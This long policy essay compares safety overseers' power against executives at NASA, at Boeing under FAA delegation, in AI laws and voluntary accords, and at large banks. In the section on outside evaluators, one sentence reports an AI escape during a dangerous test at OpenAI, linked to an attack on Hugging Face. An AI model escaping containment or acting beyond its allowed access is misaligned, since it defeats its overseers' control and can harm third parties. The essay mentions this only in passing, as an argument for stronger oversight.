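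### Where a company can bind itself more firmly

Companies now have their greatest advantage over government in protecting overseers from dismissal. A chief executive does not have the president's constitutional powers, so a company may let outsiders choose the people who supervise her, as Anthropic does through its trust, or forbid the removal of members of an oversight body over their decisions, as Meta does for its Oversight Board. The courts would very likely strike down either form of independence from the president if Congress gave it to a regulator with the FTC's powers.

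Companies can also make commitments, such as contracts, that still bind them after every director has left. By contrast, one Congress cannot stop the next from repealing its laws, and an agency generally cannot promise never to change a regulation. OpenAI cannot end its agreement with California's attorney general on its own, and Meta cannot take back the money it put into the Oversight Board's trust. A company's certificate of incorporation can also require a supermajority vote to weaken a safety body.

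Pinckney's objection to councils applies to these arrangements too. A chief executive could release a dangerous model and deflect blame by pointing out that her safety committee had approved it. The Supreme Court's remedy, a single leader whom the public can vote out, does not exist in a company. Stockholders can replace the board, but they may have profited from the release, and most of the people at risk from the model have no vote. Publishing both the committee's decision and the chief executive's would make it clearer who was to blame, and would do so more directly than abolishing the committee.

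*Cook* shows which points such protections should cover. Because the law said only "for cause", the parties argued about what counts as a cause, who judges it, whether the official gets a hearing and whether she stays in office during the lawsuit. A company that wants to protect a safety officer can settle all four points in advance. If it doesn't specify whether she stays in office during a dispute, her replacement may approve the release a year before she wins her case.

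Voting rules can protect a body even if its members are easy to dismiss. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still require a quorum or a supermajority before a commission acts. A president who dismissed too many members would then leave the commission unable to act until the Senate confirmed new ones. In a company, such a rule would block a chief executive's launch after she removed too many members of the safety body, but only if a release needs the body's consent. If a release may go ahead unless the body objects, the rule would help her, because the remaining members could not vote to object.

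## NASA and aircraft certification: engineers whose approval managers cannot give

NASA lets its staff take a technical disagreement up to its head, the Administrator. It also requires some approvals from engineers who do not report to the programme's manager. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which decides whether aircraft are safe to fly, instead hands much of that decision to employees of the manufacturer, and then has to protect them from their own managers.

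### Challenger and Columbia

On 27 January 1986, the evening before the space shuttle Challenger launched, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built its booster rockets, advised NASA to wait for warmer weather. They feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber seals in the boosters' joints and let hot gas escape. NASA managers disputed the evidence on a conference call. Thiokol's team then talked privately, and a senior executive told the vice-president for engineering to think like a manager instead of an engineer. Four Thiokol executives approved the launch over the engineers' objections. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died.

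Thiokol's engineers could only advise, so their executives were entitled to overrule them. The NASA officials who gave the final go-ahead for the Challenger launch did not know that Thiokol had first advised against it.

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam hit the shuttle Columbia's left wing during launch. Engineers asked for satellite images of the damage, but mission managers did not pursue the requests because they did not think foam could endanger the shuttle. Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

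The commission on the Challenger accident criticised NASA's "silent safety" system for lacking money, staff, independence and authority. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that it had expected to find a vigorous safety organisation, but it found that much of this weakness remained. The shuttle programme's managers were responsible for cost and schedule but could also waive technical requirements, and safety staff depended on the programme for funding. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board, said in a report by Warwick for FlightGlobal. The design rules did not allow foam to come off the fuel tank, but it had done so on many earlier flights, and managers had gradually come to treat it as a maintenance problem.

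The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority to control technical requirements and every waiver of them. According to the text that Spaceflight Now published, NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly. The authority would also analyse hazards, verify that a shuttle was ready to launch, and decide what counted as an anomaly. That last power would have made it much harder for managers to bypass the authority by calling a problem routine. The board wanted a detailed plan for the authority before shuttles flew again, and annual reports to Congress afterwards.

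### The system NASA uses now

NASA set up the authority before shuttle flights resumed in July 2005 but soon departed from the board's design. Michael Griffin, who had become Administrator that spring, and the chief engineer moved the authority into the existing engineering departments at NASA's field centres. This brought the engineers who held it closer to the programmes, so they knew the hardware better but were less independent of the people they were checking.

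NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, from 2008, list three technical authorities, which by then covered every spaceflight programme. They are for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health and medical matters. A programme manager reports to the mission directorate, the headquarters division that runs the programme. Engineering authority follows a separate line, which runs from the project's chief engineer through the field centre's engineering director and the centre director to the Administrator's office, according to a chart in NASA's *Technical Authority Process*. Safety and medical staff have their own chiefs at headquarters. Funding for the people who hold technical authority comes from outside the programme's budget, so a manager cannot cut off the salary of an engineer who objects.

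Revision F of NASA's rules for spaceflight programmes, which dates from 2021 and still appears to apply, keeps both technical authority and a process for formal dissent. The programme manager formally accepts any safety risk that remains after the engineers have done what they can, but each technical authority concerned must first agree, on technical grounds, that the risk is acceptable. If the risk could kill people, those who would take it, or their representatives, must also consent.

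Suppose tests before a crewed flight show that a valve sometimes sticks. The programme manager thinks the backup valve makes the flight safe enough, but the chief engineer disagrees. The manager can replace the valve, run more tests, or take the disagreement to the next level of management. She cannot record the risk as accepted and launch without the chief engineer's agreement, which she has no authority to give on the engineer's behalf.

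An engineer without technical authority can use the same route. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQ's* defines a dissent as a disagreement that one person considers important enough for higher management to review. The dissenter must ask for it to go on record. The two sides write down the facts they agree on and their separate arguments, then take them to the next level of the authorities involved. Managers one level above that also get notice, which makes it harder for the first reviewer to suppress the dissent. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can appeal as far up as the Administrator. The present name, "formal dissent", dates from a revision in August 2020 (NASA, 2023).

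The Administrator can overrule everyone, because both lines of authority come from him. In June 2006 Griffin approved the second shuttle flight after Columbia, although his chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and his safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, had recommended against it because they were worried about foam on parts of the tank that NASA had not yet redesigned. Griffin argued that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged, and that waiting would leave less time for the remaining flights before the shuttle's retirement. Because the crew had that refuge, Scolese and O'Connor did not contest the decision. The shuttle Discovery returned safely in July.

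Griffin was the one person entitled to overrule the objections. Unlike the officials who approved Challenger's launch, he knew who had objected and why, and he took responsibility in public. One safe flight is weak evidence that the risk was acceptable. The schedule also influenced his decision, though he could fairly argue that a delay could lead to rushed flights later, with their own risks.

In 2026 NASA reorganised the top of its programme and engineering reporting lines. The mission directorates now report directly to the Administrator, Jared Isaacman. Centre directors report to the associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, who has also become chief engineer, as NASA announced and SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Announces Major Reorganization* confirmed. Programme managers and engineers therefore have separate bosses until their lines meet at Isaacman. But an engineer who disagrees with the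 chief engineer can no longer appeal to the associate administrator for an independent review, because Kshatriya holds both posts. NASA's list of senior officials still names a separate safety chief, Nathan Vassberg.

### NASA's record since Columbia

In a 2005 report reproduced by SpaceRef, an outside task group concluded that NASA had met the intent of the accident board's management recommendations. But in critical observations also on SpaceRef, some of the group's members wrote that, although they admired the workforce, failures of leadership had made the return to flight more complicated, costly and slow than necessary.

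NASA flew 22 more shuttle missions before retiring the fleet in 2011 and lost none of them, but this is weak evidence that the reforms worked. The shuttle had suffered two fatal accidents in 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 flights in a row without a loss was about two in three. NASA had also redesigned parts of the tank and started inspecting the shuttle's heat shield in orbit, so better hardware and inspections could explain any improvement.

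NASA's decision about Boeing's Starliner capsule in August 2024 is more encouraging. Thrusters had failed while the capsule was carrying two astronauts to the International Space Station. Boeing considered it safe for the return journey, but NASA sent it back empty and brought the astronauts home months later with SpaceX, a competitor. Bill Nelson, then NASA's Administrator, linked the decision to the lessons of Challenger and Columbia. The capsule landed without serious trouble, so Boeing may have been right that it was safe. Still, NASA had accepted considerable cost and embarrassment because its engineers could not predict how the thrusters would behave.

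### How Boeing's employees act for the FAA

Before an airline can fly a new model, the manufacturer must show the FAA that the design meets the agency's safety rules. Each finished aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate. Congress has allowed the federal government to delegate parts of this work since the 1920s, according to the *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, a report by outside and government specialists that the FAA released in February 2024. A 2005 rule extended delegation to whole organisations. Boeing received its first authorisations under this system in 2009.

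The company holds the authorisation, but a separate unit of its employees uses it. Boeing's unit has more than 1,000 members, who approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft. While doing this work, they represent the FAA and must act independently of Boeing, but they are otherwise ordinary employees whose pay and careers depend on the company.

A unit member might inspect a 737 that the factory wants to deliver on Friday and find that a part does not meet the approved design. Her refusal counts as the FAA's, so the factory manager cannot sign the approval for her. He can fix the part or ask the FAA to take a different view, but it would be much quicker to pressure her into approving it.

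Members of the unit had complained of pressure well before the two 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which led to the shareholder case against Boeing's directors. In a 2016 company survey that a House of Representatives committee obtained, 39 percent of respondents reported possible undue pressure, and some 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

### The ban on interference

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act makes it illegal for a supervisor at a maker of large passenger aircraft to interfere with a unit member's certification work, and the FAA can fine that supervisor personally. Interference includes harassment, berating and threats that a reasonable person would see as an attempt to influence the member improperly. It also includes giving the member other duties that conflict with the certification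 work.

The Act also requires the FAA to approve each new unit member individually and forbids the company to stop members from talking to FAA staff. Members must report interference internally, and the company must investigate it and inform the FAA.

These rules protect engineers much better against threats than against being held back in their careers. Under the Act, statements and behaviour are unlawful only if they are "blatant or egregious". A small pay rise nine months after an engineer makes an unwelcome decision can be retaliation, against which the Act gives whistleblowers some protection. But she would need evidence that her manager was punishing her, and he could usually attribute the small rise to her performance.

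Part of an earlier case was hard to prove. In February 2021 the FAA settled two cases against Boeing for $1,217,854 over alleged pressure on unit members, some of it at the company's South Carolina plant, as Insurance Journal (2021) reported. The FAA had also alleged that Boeing retaliated against a manager in the unit who had filed a report about undue pressure. It dropped this allegation after reviewing the evidence again, according to the FAA's *2021 Signed Interference Settlement Agreement* (2022), and cut the penalty by $33,333, which is all Boeing would have paid for the retaliation if the agency had proved it.

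Boeing agreed that the remaining violations would count against it in future cases. The FAA announced at the time that the new Act would let it impose larger penalties.

### What the expert panel found

The 2020 Act required an independent review of how manufacturers use their delegated powers. The review panel began work in March 2023, interviewed more than 250 people at Boeing and the FAA, and examined seven employee surveys. Boeing had reorganised the unit in 2021, separating its managers from the design engineers and business divisions, and had added an ombudsperson for unit members in 2022.

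The panel concluded that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but that some remained, particularly in decisions about salaries and layoffs. Some members reported that their bosses' behaviour or their own assignments had changed after they raised concerns. Some engineers rarely dealt with their new supervisors and in practice still answered to their old ones. Boeing's written procedures still described the old structure.

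An engineer's ordinary supervisor had authority over her pay and career and could also take part in the annual audit of her certification work. In some cases, managers who handled pay and discipline might also have to investigate safety reports from their own departments. Many employees doubted that the company's reporting system would keep them anonymous and preferred to speak to their managers. Speaking to a good manager may work well, but the panel could not verify that anyone tracked those reports.

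Boeing's executives had a fairly small financial reason to protect the unit. The panel calculated that product safety made up about 4 percent of their annual bonus for 2022, although their long-term incentives also required training in safety management. The panel could not tell whether the company's reforms had worked, because Boeing gave it no measurements of their effect.

The panel also found a weakness in the FAA itself. FAA employees described cases in which their managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both a unit member and the FAA team supervising the unit, without consulting either. The factory manager in the earlier example therefore doesn't always need to pressure the member, because a senior official in Washington can lawfully reverse the member's decision if Boeing persuades them to. The panel recommended that FAA managers consult the supervising team first,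 but did not object to the FAA having the final say.

A shortage of experts made all of this worse. Experienced unit members were leaving or retiring faster than Boeing replaced them, and the FAA was losing people too. The remaining specialists had more certification work and less time to train successors. The shortage gives a stubborn expert some protection, because her manager may struggle to replace her. But a novice with no mentor is easier to talk out of a correct objection, and the FAA is less likely to notice if it has also lost its experts.

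These findings come mostly from interviews, so they do not show how often interference happened. Some employees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them before the interviews, which may have made others more guarded. In September 2024 the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone (FAA, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, 2024).

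### The 2025 penalties

In January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. None of the 177 people aboard was seriously injured. Michigan Public (2025) reported that investigators blamed lapses in Boeing's manufacturing and safety oversight and ineffective FAA inspections and audits. The accident was mainly a failure of production control, so it is not evidence that anyone overruled a unit member.

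The FAA (2025) did find such an attempt in its wider investigation. A Boeing employee outside the unit had pressured a member to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had already found that the aircraft did not comply with the standards. On 12 September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3,139,319 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. These included hundreds of breaches of quality rules at Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems, and Boeing's presentation of two unairworthy aircraft for certification.

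The FAA did not disclose whether the member gave in, or how much of the fine was for the pressure. It does not appear to have penalised the employee who pressured the member. The 2020 ban covers supervisors, and BNN Bloomberg's *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026) describes the employee only as a co-worker. If he was not a supervisor, the FAA could still act against Boeing, because a company with delegated authority must protect its unit members from interference by anyone.

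Boeing paid the full amount in January 2026, but the public learned of the payment only in September. The FAA had asked for the maximum the law allowed, but the fine equalled only about 25 minutes of Boeing's 2024 revenue. Senator Richard Blumenthal called such fines "easily absorbed as the cost of doing business". He has a point, since late deliveries can cost a manufacturer far more than $3 million. However, the FAA can also restrict Boeing's production or withdraw the authority it has delegated to the company, and either would cost Boeing much more than the fine.

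The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. *Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA capped 737 MAX production after the 2024 blowout and did not lift the cap until October 2025.

In September 2025, the month it proposed the fine, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing certificates for some aircraft, with the two organisations alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) reported that production quality over eight months was comparable whichever organisation issued the certificates, and it returned the whole task to Boeing from 20 July 2026. It had renewed Boeing's wider delegation for three years in May 2025.

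Alternating weeks gave the FAA a better comparison than a before-and-after study would have, because the FAA and Boeing were certifying aircraft from the same factories over the same period. But Boeing's managers knew the FAA was watching, which gave them a strong reason to behave well. The trial therefore can't show what happens when a delivery is late and nobody is comparing results, although the FAA says it will continue its inspections and audits.

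### The two designs side by side

| Question | NASA's technical authorities | Boeing's delegated unit |
|---|---|---|
| Which instrument grants the power? | NASA's rules and the Administrator's delegation | Federal law, FAA regulations and the FAA's authorisation |
| Decide, delay or advise? | Decide whether they agree to a risk; without their agreement, the programme cannot accept it | Decide for the FAA |
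| Who judges what falls within it? | The authorities and managers, with disputes going upwards | The FAA, which approves the unit's procedures |
| Who can reverse a decision? | Higher levels of management, and finally the Administrator | The FAA, but nobody at Boeing |
| Who can remove members or rewrite the grant? | Senior technical officials can reassign them; the Administrator can change the rules | Boeing controls their jobs; the FAA can withdraw its approval or the delegation |
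| Who can enforce the power? | The authorities, by withholding agreement or appealing | The FAA, through fines and restrictions |

Boeing's unit has stronger legal backing than NASA's engineers, because no Boeing executive can lawfully reverse its decisions, while NASA's Administrator can overrule them. But NASA gives its technical staff more practical independence from programme managers, through separate funding and a separate line of command. The Boeing panel's evidence suggests that this independence matters a great deal, since a member of the unit may have the FAA's full authority and still depend on her manager for a raise.

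Griffin's 2006 decision to launch showed that separate funding does not remove schedule pressure when the person at the top feels it too. The formal dissent process at least brought the disagreement into the open before the launch. At Boeing, the law supported the member who found that the 737 MAX did not meet the standards, but the public learned of the pressure more than a year and a half later.

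## AI laws and voluntary accords on authority inside companies

The main AI laws in Europe and the United States require a company to write down how it handles dangerous models, and some penalise it for departing from what it wrote, but they mostly let the company choose who makes the decisions. Congress went further with Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes, making it illegal for the company's supervisors to interfere with the employees who certify aircraft for the FAA.

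Suppose a Californian company's published framework requires a committee of senior safety staff to confirm that safeguards work before the company sells any model that could greatly help hackers. The committee tests the newest model, finds that a filter fails too often, and refuses to approve the release. The chief executive orders it anyway. Company law probably lets her do this, because the committee's members are employees and its role exists only in a published policy.

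### Europe: a recommended structure

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as large-scale threats to public health or security. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out how they can do so. The code is voluntary (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025), and a developer may show in other ways that it obeys the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, while Meta refused. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, examine models and order recalls.

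The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), commits signatories to defining who is responsible for these risks at every level of the company. It divides the work into four jobs and recommends who should hold each one.

| Job | What it involves | Recommended holder |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risks | A committee of the supervisory board, or an independent council or board |
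| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives who also run research or products |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with risk management and checking it, including risk assessments | At least one executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Telling the overseers whether the company's measures are adequate | For example, the head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate |

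A company that adopts this structure, adapted to the risks of its models, is presumed to have allocated responsibility properly. It may organise itself differently, but then it has to defend its choice. The rule against combining monitoring with research could affect Anthropic, because Jared Kaplan was already its chief science officer when he became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024. He would therefore suit the ownership role better than the monitoring one. Anthropic could assign monitoring to another executive and still benefit from the presumption.

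None of the four jobs includes approving a release. A board committee can oversee the whole process without voting on a model, and the chief executive may still overrule the monitoring executive. The code treats a framework or risk report as "confirmed" once it has the approvals that the company's own procedures require, so each company chooses who must approve these documents.

Signatories must also ensure that people in these jobs have enough staff, money, information and computing power. If OpenAI relies on its Safety and Security Committee for oversight, the committee could cite this commitment when asking for its own analysts.

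In the example, the chief executive's main problem would be the Model Report, which a signatory must give the Commission's AI Office by the time a model goes on the market. In it, the company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and describe how it decided to proceed, including whether and how outside evaluators influenced the decision. An honest description would mention the committee's refusal. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must send the justification and the account of the decision without delay.

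The release could also breach the code's requirement that risks be acceptable, no matter who approved it. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks the Act up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. But the report isn't due until the model goes on sale, so the AI Office might not learn of the refusal before Monday.

### California: keeping to the published framework

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which include incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

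The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and what internal governance it has to put the framework into practice. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. A company could therefore lawfully write that its chief executive decides alone.

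The company in the example promised its committee a veto, so the order to release the model breaks the law. SB 53 works here much like the *Accardi* rule, which bound the U.S. attorney general to his own regulation until he repealed it. Similarly, if the chief executive has the authority to rewrite the framework, she can remove the committee's veto on Friday and release the model on Monday, because the company has 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons. SB 53 does not clearly settle whether the old version would still apply on Monday. California's attorney general could argue that it would, because it was the only version the public had seen.

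If she ignores the framework, the company faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $1 million every eight minutes. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and SB 53 gives him no express power to stop the release. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results by the time of the release. A materially misleading statement about following its framework is another violation, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

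The indirect effect on directors may be greater than the fine. Delaware courts rarely hold directors liable for failing to oversee a lawful business risk, but they take lawbreaking more seriously. SB 53 turns the breach of a company policy into a breach of state law. Directors who knew of the committee's refusal and let the release go ahead would be in a weaker legal position than before the law existed.

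A company can limit its legal exposure by choosing what to put in its framework. If SB 53 covers only OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework, which leaves out the Safety Advisory Group's role in judging danger thresholds, Altman could ignore the group without penalty.

### What the committee's members can do

SB 53 also gives some protection to employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not punish them for reporting a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. If a committee member is dismissed and shows that her report contributed to the decision, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can temporarily protect her job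 while the case continues, but this does not delay the model's release.

These provisions do not protect disclosures to journalists or outside experts. During the dispute at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, three researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to work with outside experts.

Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses the chief executive, the company does not have to share it with her but must still give it to the other directors. This could help inform the board when an executive controls what it hears, but directors might not see a report for three months, which is too late for a dispute over a release planned within days.

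The reports may not automatically reach the safety bodies that need them most. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, is not a director of the company that develops its models. He should still get the reports, because OpenAI's agreement with California entitles him to the safety information that those directors receive. The trustees who elect most of Anthropic's board are neither officers nor directors, so SB 53 gives them no right to the reports.

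### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to name senior staff responsible for compliance and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act close to California's law, with a published framework as its main requirement. Naming a responsible executive would have made it easier to assign blame but would not have stopped the chief executive from overruling that person.

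Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits from 2028. According to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, early proposals in California included third-party audits and a "kill switch" for certain AI, which the final law left out. An auditor who compared the company's framework with its records could find both the committee's refusal and the order to release the model. The auditor would probably find them months later and would have no vote on the release. But a chief executive who expects an audit has a reason to follow the procedure, or at least to record why she didn't.

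### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign. In June Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine advanced models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a turn towards lighter regulation, which Trump called "self-policing".

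The companies that signed the White House's four-point AI accord promised to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, and work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Each company also promised an independent board committee to "oversee and receive reports from the teams operating the controls" and from the auditors, and to "ensure any issues identified are remediated" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

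As written, this is a firmer commitment to a board committee than the European code, which a company can satisfy without one. The word "ensure" also suggests that the committee should be able to order repairs, which a committee of directors can do if the board gives it that authority. But the clause does not mention release decisions or require the company to fix a problem before launch. In the example, the committee could receive a report on the failing filter a month after the release, order a repair, and still comply with the accord.

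The clause does not define "independent" either. The European code defines an independent outside party as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. Under the clause, directors elected by Mark Zuckerberg's votes might count as independent at Meta, and Anthropic could designate its existing two-member committee. The promise may change more at Google, whose public documents describe no board committee with authority over Gemini releases.

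The companies have similar freedom over the audits, with no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Avani Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI assurance services, sees a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). She has a commercial interest in accreditation rules, but her question is fair, because a company that may choose its auditor and the testing method can avoid the auditor most likely to embarrass it.

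The signatories met with the administration's AI task force on 3 December to discuss how to carry out the accord. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) identifies the task force as the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027.

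The White House described the board committees more cautiously, saying that each company "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet" by 31 January to review compliance with the accord. The auditors are therefore due a month before the committees' target date. Where no suitable committee exists yet, management may choose the auditor who will later report to the committee on management's controls.

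The accord leaves open whether its steps will become law. For now, its main legal effect may come through California's SB 53, under which a developer could face a penalty for a materially false statement about its audits or controls for catastrophic risk.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to match this. Such evaluators could notice what an annual audit would miss, such as staff restarting a dangerous test after an earlier escape, as happened at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face. They would need to see internal tests and incidents as well as models nearly ready for sale.

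Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's published release process gives outside evaluators a vote. Evaluators can therefore stop a release only by persuading someone who has the power to do so, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer or OpenAI's safety committee.

It therefore matters a great deal whom the evaluator reports to. If the evaluator in the example reports only to the chief executive, the chief executive learns nothing new. At OpenAI, reporting directly to the safety committee would give its part-time members information that management had not selected. At Anthropic, the trustees could use such a report to decide whether to request an external review or replace directors, though neither step would necessarily delay the launch.

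The European code already gives outside evaluators a way to reach a regulator, the AI Office. A signatory must include their available reports in its Model Report and explain why it chose those evaluators, or justify using none. The evaluators can decide whether to publish their findings, within the limits of their confidentiality agreements. If the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI had the same access to the AI Office, a chief executive could still reject their advice but would find it much harder to keep the disagreement inside the company.

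### Should the law prescribe the structure?

AI companies have very different structures, which is a good reason to let them decide how to divide authority internally. A nonprofit controls OpenAI, a trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, and Google DeepMind belongs to a much larger company. A law requiring every developer to have a board safety committee might add nothing at Anthropic, which already has a weak one. Formal structure can also be misleading. After Boeing reorganised its certification unit, some engineers in practice still answered to their old bosses.

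American states also face a legal difficulty, because courts normally apply the law of the state of incorporation to a company's internal affairs, including its directors' powers. If California required a particular board committee of a Delaware company to approve each release, the company could argue that California was regulating a matter governed by Delaware law. California could reply that this was a safety rule, like requiring a qualified engineer to sign off on a bridge. Requiring companies to publish a framework and follow it largely avoids this dispute.

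But laws that punish a company only for breaking its own promises make vague promises safer than precise ones. The company in the example broke SB 53 because its framework gave the decision to a committee. A rival might have written, as Google does, that "the appropriate governance function" must accept the risk. Its chief executive could then make the same decision about the same model without breaking the law, if she counts as the appropriate function.

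Companies may be responding to this incentive. Google DeepMind named several possible approving councils in its February 2025 framework but none in the April 2026 version, after SB 53 took effect. The document OpenAI wrote for legal compliance omits the advisory group's power to judge thresholds. Both companies may have had other reasons, such as reorganisations or new European legal requirements, so the timing is only suggestive. A modest remedy would be to require each framework to name the person or body that decides on a release and anyone who can reverse the decision, while still letting the company choose whom to name.

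The best evidence for stronger rules comes from OpenAI, whose commitments to two attorneys general let its safety committee require safeguards, up to halting a release. No AI company's board committee is publicly known to have a stronger power. But the attorneys general had unusual leverage because OpenAI didn't want them to oppose its restructuring, and the committee's power has not yet been publicly tested against a determined chief executive.

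Signatories must tell the European AI Office how they reached each decision to proceed, so the office may be the first regulator able to judge whether requiring companies to describe how they decide is enough. If the reports repeatedly show chief executives releasing models against the advice of their safety staff, there will be a strong case for prescribing who decides. The public may not see that evidence, because signatories publish only summaries of their reports, and the code does not require those summaries to explain how the company decided.

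## Proposals for safety officers and committees that a chief executive cannot overrule

AI laws mostly let each company choose who approves a release. Researchers have proposed firmer structures that companies could adopt or legislatures could require. Many of the ideas come from banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators made large banks give one senior executive the job of monitoring the risks the rest of the bank takes.

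### The chief risk officer of a large bank

The Federal Reserve's rule, in eCFR's *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies*, requires banking groups with at least $100 billion in assets to have a chief risk officer who reports directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The officer oversees the group's risk limits and the checks on whether its traders and lenders keep to them. The officer's pay must be consistent with an objective assessment of risk, so a bonus that depended mainly on trading profits would be hard to defend.

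The risk committee must deal only with risk. It must meet at least once a quarter, keep records of its decisions and include someone who has managed risk at a large financial firm. Its chair cannot have worked for the group in the past three years.

The Fed's rule does not specify who can dismiss the chief risk officer. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, does so in its guidelines for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. The board or its risk committee approves the appointment, removal and pay of the risk executive, who has unrestricted access to the directors. The risk executive's department should tell the directors if it disagrees significantly with the chief executive about a risk.

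Suppose a bank's chief executive wants to buy $5 billion of risky mortgage bonds and the risk officer objects. Under the guidelines, he cannot dismiss her or cut her pay without the directors' approval, and the directors should hear about her objection. But neither the rule nor the guidelines let her veto the purchase, so a bank that wants its risk officer to have that power has to grant it itself.

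Anthropic's arrangement is almost the reverse. Its Responsible Scaling Officer can refuse to approve a release plan but has no known protection against being fired by Dario Amodei.

Regulators are moving to loosen parts of the banking rules. In December 2025 the OCC (2025) proposed raising the asset threshold for its guidelines from $50 billion to $700 billion, citing their "extreme prescriptiveness". According to Mondaq's *OCC Proposes Higher Threshold For Applying Heightened Standards*, this would cut the number of organisations covered from 31 to five, while KPMG's *OCC Heightened Standards* (2026) gives a fall from 38 to eight for banks. The OCC also asked whether banks should have more freedom to divide the work between business teams, risk managers and auditors. It does not appear to have adopted the proposal, and the $50 billion threshold was still in force in late August 2026.

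The Fed has similar plans to adjust its own thresholds for inflation and economic growth, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026). EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reported that the Fed was still considering these plans on 1 December.

Since 2 November 2026, examiners from the OCC and from another bank regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), can formally demand a correction only if a bank has broken the law or its imprudent conduct has caused, or could cause, material financial harm (Mondaq, *OCC And FDIC Redefine “Unsafe Or Unsound Practices”*, 2026). The definition of harm draws on every part of a bank's official rating except the one for management (Mondaq, *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency And Consistency*,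 2026). An examiner who finds that a profitable bank has sidelined its risk officer will therefore usually have to explain how this could lose the bank money before formally demanding a correction.

The regulators argue that examiners spent too much time on procedures and too little on financial danger. Silicon Valley Bank's failure in March 2023 offers evidence for and against this view. The bank's losses on long-term bonds were visible in its accounts, but it had also gone about eight months of 2022 without a chief risk officer.

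### Do strong risk officers make banks safer?

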